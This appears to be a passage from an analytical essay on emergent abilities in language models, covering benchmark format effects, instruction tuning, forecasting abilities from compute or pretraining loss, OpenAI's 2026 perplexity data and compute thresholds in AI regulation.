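On MMLU, the model sees the options and must pick a letter. On ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), it usually sees only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. This format, called a cloze test, requires no skill with lettered options.

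Newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag in the usual cloze form. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers gave it in cloze form.

Skill with multiple-choice questions explains all three results, but memorised answers can't easily do so. A model that had memorised the text of MMLU's answers should keep its advantage in cloze form. A model that had memorised only the letters might lose that advantage, but that wouldn't explain why a lead appears on ARC and HellaSwag after rewording.

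There is no equivalent test for GSM8K, where a model must calculate a numerical answer. The fine-tuning data consists of hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, from which a model could learn a good deal of mathematics. The equal scores after fine-tuning show that newer models' lead can come from practice with similar problems, but not that the practice taught only a format.

The adjustment also works less well on harder tests. It removed only 19% of the newer models' lead on MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning data didn't match these tests closely enough. When they cut each MMLU Pro question to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant, which supports their explanation for that test. On MATH, the newer models may just be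 better at mathematics.

#### The effect on the threshold

For the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the MMLU threshold repeatedly during fine-tuning. It began at about 10²² FLOP, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia family. After 64,000 examples it was about 6·10²⁰ FLOP, the scale of the 410-million Pythia, or about 17 times lower. (More fine-tuning data moves it further.)

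After fine-tuning, the sudden rise in accuracy also largely disappeared. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after it. The scoring rule didn't change, so the curve became smoother for a different reason from the one in the dispute over metrics.

64,000 fine-tuning questions of average length contain about 20 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the text in Pythia's pretraining. A model is unlikely to learn much of 57 academic subjects from so little text, so the threshold of 10²² FLOP was probably in large part a threshold for handling multiple-choice questions.

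### Three explanations of the gains

Instruction tuning might reveal an ability that the model gained in pretraining, teach the ability itself, or teach the format of the test. Different explanations can hold for different tasks, and learning the format can itself reveal knowledge the model already had.

The main reason to think that instruction tuning reveals abilities the model already has is that it takes so little training. FLAN's tuning used about 250 million tokens, less than a thousandth of LaMDA's pretraining text. *LLaMA* (2023) likewise reports that "a very small amount of finetuning" on instructions raised the MMLU score of Meta's 65-billion-parameter model. There is also direct evidence that a prompt can hide what a model can do. With the same parameters, T0 scored 33.7% on HellaSwag when the prompt included instructions and 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed them.

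The format of the tuning data also matters. When Longpre and colleagues removed prompts containing solved examples from their collection, T5's MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 38.7% when the test prompts included solved examples, but by only three points when they didn't. Tuning helped less when the format was already familiar from pretraining. In FLAN, it improved results on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph.

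Tuning most plausibly teaches new ability in mathematics. Worked solutions show a model which steps to take, and R1-Distill's large lead over Alibaba's instruction-tuned model is hard to explain by format alone. Some of the gain may still come from making the model use methods it had already seen in pretraining.

### In-context learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) make another version of the argument that tuning reveals something already present. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, they argue that most apparent emergent abilities are in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning is a model's capacity to pick up a task from solved examples in its prompt.

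In the first test, which gave no examples in the prompt, the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 showed a clear, unpredictable rise above chance on only two of 22 tasks. Those two tasks, which don't require reasoning, test grammar with nonsense words and recall of facts about Hinduism.

Lu and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned 770-million-parameter T5, given no examples, with the untuned 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J, given five. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat chance or neither did. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning probably lets a model turn an instruction into the form that in-context learning needs, which they call implicit in-context learning.

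The overlap is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since two models can solve the same tasks just because those tasks are easy. The choice of T5 creates another difficulty. Lu and colleagues picked it because examples in the prompt don't help it at all, which they take to mean that it is too small for ordinary in-context learning. They then need to explain how it can use the same capacity implicitly, which they leave to future work.

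Their first result is better supported, but its meaning depends on what counts as having an ability. An untuned model continues text, so it may fail because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question. Lu and colleagues reworded their prompts and checked outputs by hand to reduce this problem. They also hold that success with examples in the prompt shouldn't count, because the examples are a form of training. They infer that language models show no sign of hidden dangerous abilities.

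An ability that needs only a few examples or an inexpensive round of tuning is available in practice, whatever its origin. Users can easily write examples into a prompt, and developers rarely release a model for general use without tuning it. The origin still matters for predicting performance on other tasks, because a format learned from one benchmark may not help on a task that looks different.

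### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest way to check whether a model had knowledge before tuning is to give the untuned model a cloze test. If it beats chance there and fails only when the options are lettered, it had the knowledge but couldn't handle the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find that MMLU scores rise more smoothly with compute on cloze tests than with lettered options, which suggests that many small models had some of the knowledge before tuning.

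A stronger experiment would control which facts the model learns in pretraining. Researchers could pretrain two identical models, one on text that includes biographies of invented people, as Gu and colleagues did. They would then tune both on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. If only the model trained on the biographies could answer questions about those people, tuning must have revealed stored knowledge, because the tuning data contained none of the answers.

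Testing this in mathematics requires a different comparison, between tuning on correct solutions and tuning on solutions with the same layout but wrong reasoning. If both raised scores equally, the gain would come from format or from ability the model already had. If correct solutions raised scores much more, that would suggest that tuning taught the model a new ability, especially if it then solved problems that the untuned model never solves in many attempts.

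## What moving thresholds do to forecasts based on compute

Training budgets are easier to project than abilities, so it is tempting to forecast abilities from budgets. In its simplest form the argument has three steps:

1. An ability needs a fixed amount of training compute, *C*.
2. The largest training runs will reach *C* in year *Y*.
3. Therefore the ability will arrive in year *Y*.

The first step is false. PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 tasks with about half the compute at which LaMDA still failed, and fine-tuning on 64,000 questions lowered the MMLU threshold of older models by a factor of about 17. A published threshold is only an upper bound on the compute an ability needs. For an ability that no model has shown yet, there is no published threshold, so the forecaster has to guess *C*.

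As an invented example, suppose an ability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's training recipe, the largest current run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest run grows fourfold each year. The last column assumes that better recipes halve the requirement every year.

| Year (invented example) | Largest run (FLOP) | Needed with a fixed recipe | Needed with improving recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0·10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 1.0·10²⁷ |
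| 1 | 4.0·10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 5.0·10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.6·10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2.5·10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.4·10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1.3·10²⁶ |
| 4 | 2.6·10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 6.3·10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.0·10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 3.1·10²⁵ |

If the requirement starts out *G* times larger than the largest run, budgets grow by a factor *g* each year and the requirement falls by a factor *h*, the wait in years is

log *G* / log(*g* · *h*)

Here *G* is 1,000. The gap closes in 5.0 years with growth alone (*g* = 4, *h* = 1) and in 3.3 years if recipes also improve (*g* = 4, *h* = 2).

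The error is much larger for a developer whose budget never grows. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP never gains the ability with a fixed recipe, but gains it in ten years if the compute requirement halves every year.

Real training recipes don't improve this steadily. A single 17-fold drop in the threshold, like the one from fine-tuning on MMLU-style questions, has about the same effect as two years of compute budgets growing fourfold a year, and a forecaster may not anticipate it.

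### How fast the requirement falls

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated the rate directly for small models. They collected one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year, which is close to the halving in the invented example.

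Patel and Han themselves raise the main objections to applying these figures to large models. Their runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully filtered text, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' capacity argument. A large model can make use of more text, and heavy filtering can leave so little that the model must train on the same material many times. The factor of 12 may therefore be too high for large models.

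The factor of 3.7 probably understates the value of better model design. Patel and Han think design work mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable. An experiment with a small, fixed budget can't detect that benefit.

The data figure may also partly reflect training on the test task, because most of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice and some recent text collections rely on filters trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. The benchmarks are easy enough for small models to make progress on, so a rate of 1.9 per year is at best a rough guide to how fast the threshold of a harder ability falls.

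### Measuring scale by loss

One fix is to base forecasts on pretraining loss instead of compute. The Chinchilla formula predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, so a forecaster who knew the loss at which an ability appears could work out which planned models would have the ability.

Du and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They tested their three models on MMLU and 11 other datasets throughout training. At equal loss, the three sizes scored about equally well, although a larger model uses far more compute per token. Scores rose from the start on eight of the 12 datasets. On the other four, which were MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, the threshold was a loss of about 2.2.

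The eight datasets without a threshold include RACE, a reading exam that Du and colleagues posed in much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU. If the MMLU threshold came only from trouble with that format, RACE should have shown one too. Du and colleagues think RACE doesn't show one because it is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer. The comparison suggests that format alone doesn't explain the MMLU threshold, though it doesn't contradict the fine-tuning results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

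The figure of 2.2 applies only to their corpus, tokenizer and architecture, for several reasons:

- **Tokenizer.** Loss is an average per token, in units called nats. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 2.2, for a total of 2,200 nats. If another tokenizer cuts the passage into 900 tokens, an equally good model has the same total but an average of 2.44.
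- **Corpus.** Some text is easier to predict than other text. Adding more computer code to the corpus lowers the average loss even if the model gets no better at exams. The corpus also affects what a model learns on the way to a given loss, which may be why the two OpenLLaMA versions left chance on MMLU at different losses on the same web text.
- **Architecture.** The average covers all kinds of text, and two designs could reach the same average with different strengths. Du and colleagues note that a model's loss on a particular answer can depend on other factors, such as its size.

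They did check Meta's LLaMA models, using losses and scores from published charts. Scores from models of different sizes again fell on one curve when plotted against loss, except for the 65-billion-parameter model early in its training. But the check covered only question answering and commonsense tasks, so it doesn't show LLaMA's threshold on MMLU or GSM8K.

Measuring thresholds by pretraining loss rather than compute accounts for the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which used the same compute but got different results because they split it differently between parameters and text. But these thresholds can still move when the training recipe changes. Instruction tuning, for example, can raise a score from chance to 49% without changing the pretraining loss. Finding a threshold also still requires training a model past it.

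### Extrapolating from fine-tuned models

Snell and colleagues try to predict the threshold before any model reaches it. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data lowers the threshold further. If the threshold moves in a regular way as the data grows, a forecaster can extrapolate back to zero fine-tuning data to estimate where the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

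They start from the formula they used to compare the two OpenLLaMA versions:

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The score stays at *B* until the loss before fine-tuning, *L*, falls to *E*, and then rises with steepness *A*. A second equation describes how *E* moves with the amount of fine-tuning data:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*

Several of these letters have appeared with other meanings. Here they stand for:

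- *D*: the number of fine-tuning examples, not the number of pretraining tokens.
- *k* and α: the size and shape of the threshold's movement as *D* grows.
- *C*: a constant that sets the starting level of *E*, not compute.

The procedure takes fairly little compute because all the checkpoints can come from one training run. Snell and colleagues took copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model from different stages of training, all still near chance with few-shot prompting. They fine-tuned each copy on samples of different sizes, often only a few hundred examples, and fitted both equations to all the scores at once. They then set *D* to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt to get *E*, the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

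They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), where the true threshold was already known from larger models. Every prediction was within 0.1 nats of it, and many were much closer. The method worked with models that had used 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the threshold required, depending on the task. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, as in the invented example, this would give six months to a year of notice.

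However, with the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, an error of 0.1 nats near 10²² FLOP is equivalent to raising or cutting compute by a factor of roughly four or five. This conversion is rough because the training text differs, but an error that large could cancel the whole lead.

The method also needs training examples that closely resemble the test. MMLU has no official training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its separate validation questions. Good training examples may be hard to find for dangerous abilities such as deception, which Snell's team hopes to predict. The fine-tuned models must also beat chance, because otherwise there is no shift in the threshold to extrapolate.

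For a dangerous ability, the forecast may also be about the wrong threshold. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can bring out the ability in today's model, anyone with those examples and access to the model's parameters can have it now, so the date when a later model will show it without fine-tuning matters less.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond the models they had, for a set of hard programming problems called APPS. They estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, assuming unchanged training data. Meta trained the next generation on about seven times as much text, so its later models can't confirm or refute the forecast.

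### The 2026 loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI released measurements that can be used to compare loss and ability over several generations of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. The published figures are log-perplexities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. This is the pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI code that the company kept out of training.

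According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. These losses are far below the 2.2 of Du and colleagues, but the two scales aren't comparable because these were measured on code, which is much more predictable than general text.

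OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The projected date for reaching that range depends heavily on which trend one extends. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to OpenAI's range would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

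There are at least two reasons not to extend the new rate into the future. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare compute almost at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up and should slow. The data fit this account reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 came nearly three years after GPT-4 but had almost the same loss.

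The measurements may also be less consistent than they look. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, and says that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small.

Even a perfectly measured trend in loss over time would not show how fast training recipes are improving. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from needing less compute to reach a given loss.

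Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers could link a loss of 0.76 to mathematical ability only after a model had reached it. Forecasts based on loss, like those based on compute, therefore need a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

#### What the loss leaves out

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A forecast based only on loss would have missed this improvement, much of which came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

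Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection in response to OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that limits on AI development based on loss would miss the contribution of reinforcement learning and encourage developers to rely on it more.

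Developers could also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one measure among several. Pachocki also acknowledges that loss does not measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

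The time a model spends on an answer is another missing factor. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain why OpenAI's loss trend bends sharply while two capability indexes don't. If so, two models with the same loss could perform similarly on short answers and very differently on long ones.

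Loss is therefore most useful for comparing successive pretrained models from one developer on the same text, and much less useful for judging what a finished product can do.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

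Anything that lowers the compute needed for an ability weakens the case for a fixed compute threshold in law. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves each year, then three years after lawmakers chose 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could match a model trained with that much compute using only 1.25·10²⁴ FLOP. The presumption would not apply to the new model, although it would be just as capable. The annual halving is an assumption, and Patel and Han's similar rate comes from tiny models, but with a slower rate the same problem would still arise later.

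Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, more and more models will exceed the compute threshold, many of them well behind the best models of their day. This is a flaw if the aim is to watch only the most advanced developers, but not if the aim is to catch every model above some absolute level of danger, because a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better recipe should be at least as capable as one that used the same compute in 2024. For that second aim, the serious error is missing capable models that fall below the threshold.

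The case for keeping the line is mainly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned parameter and token counts, but can't test the model until it exists. Unlike a test score, compute doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded or whether a question has lettered options. A developer who wanted a low test score could leave out the tuning that reveals an ability, but this would barely change the compute total.

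Compute also has an advantage over loss, because reinforcement learning adds to the Act's compute count but leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. The count covers work that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Of the two, only loss reflects better pretraining recipes. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who prefers loss for this reason, arguing that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Neither measure includes the compute a model uses while answering.

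These strengths make a compute threshold suitable as a first filter for deciding which models deserve further testing. The Act partly treats its threshold this way. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on the model's abilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for doing so.

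If recipes keep improving, those revisions should mostly lower the line. A line that is too high leaves capable models unexamined unless someone reports them. But each reduction brings in more developers, some of whom will run unnecessary tests if the line is too low. Revisions also can't keep up with every change of recipe. R1-Distill 1.5B, for example, became good at competition mathematics with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP of its own training. A line low enough to catch models like that would cover a great many harmless ones, so regulators would have to find the dangerous ones by testing what they can do.
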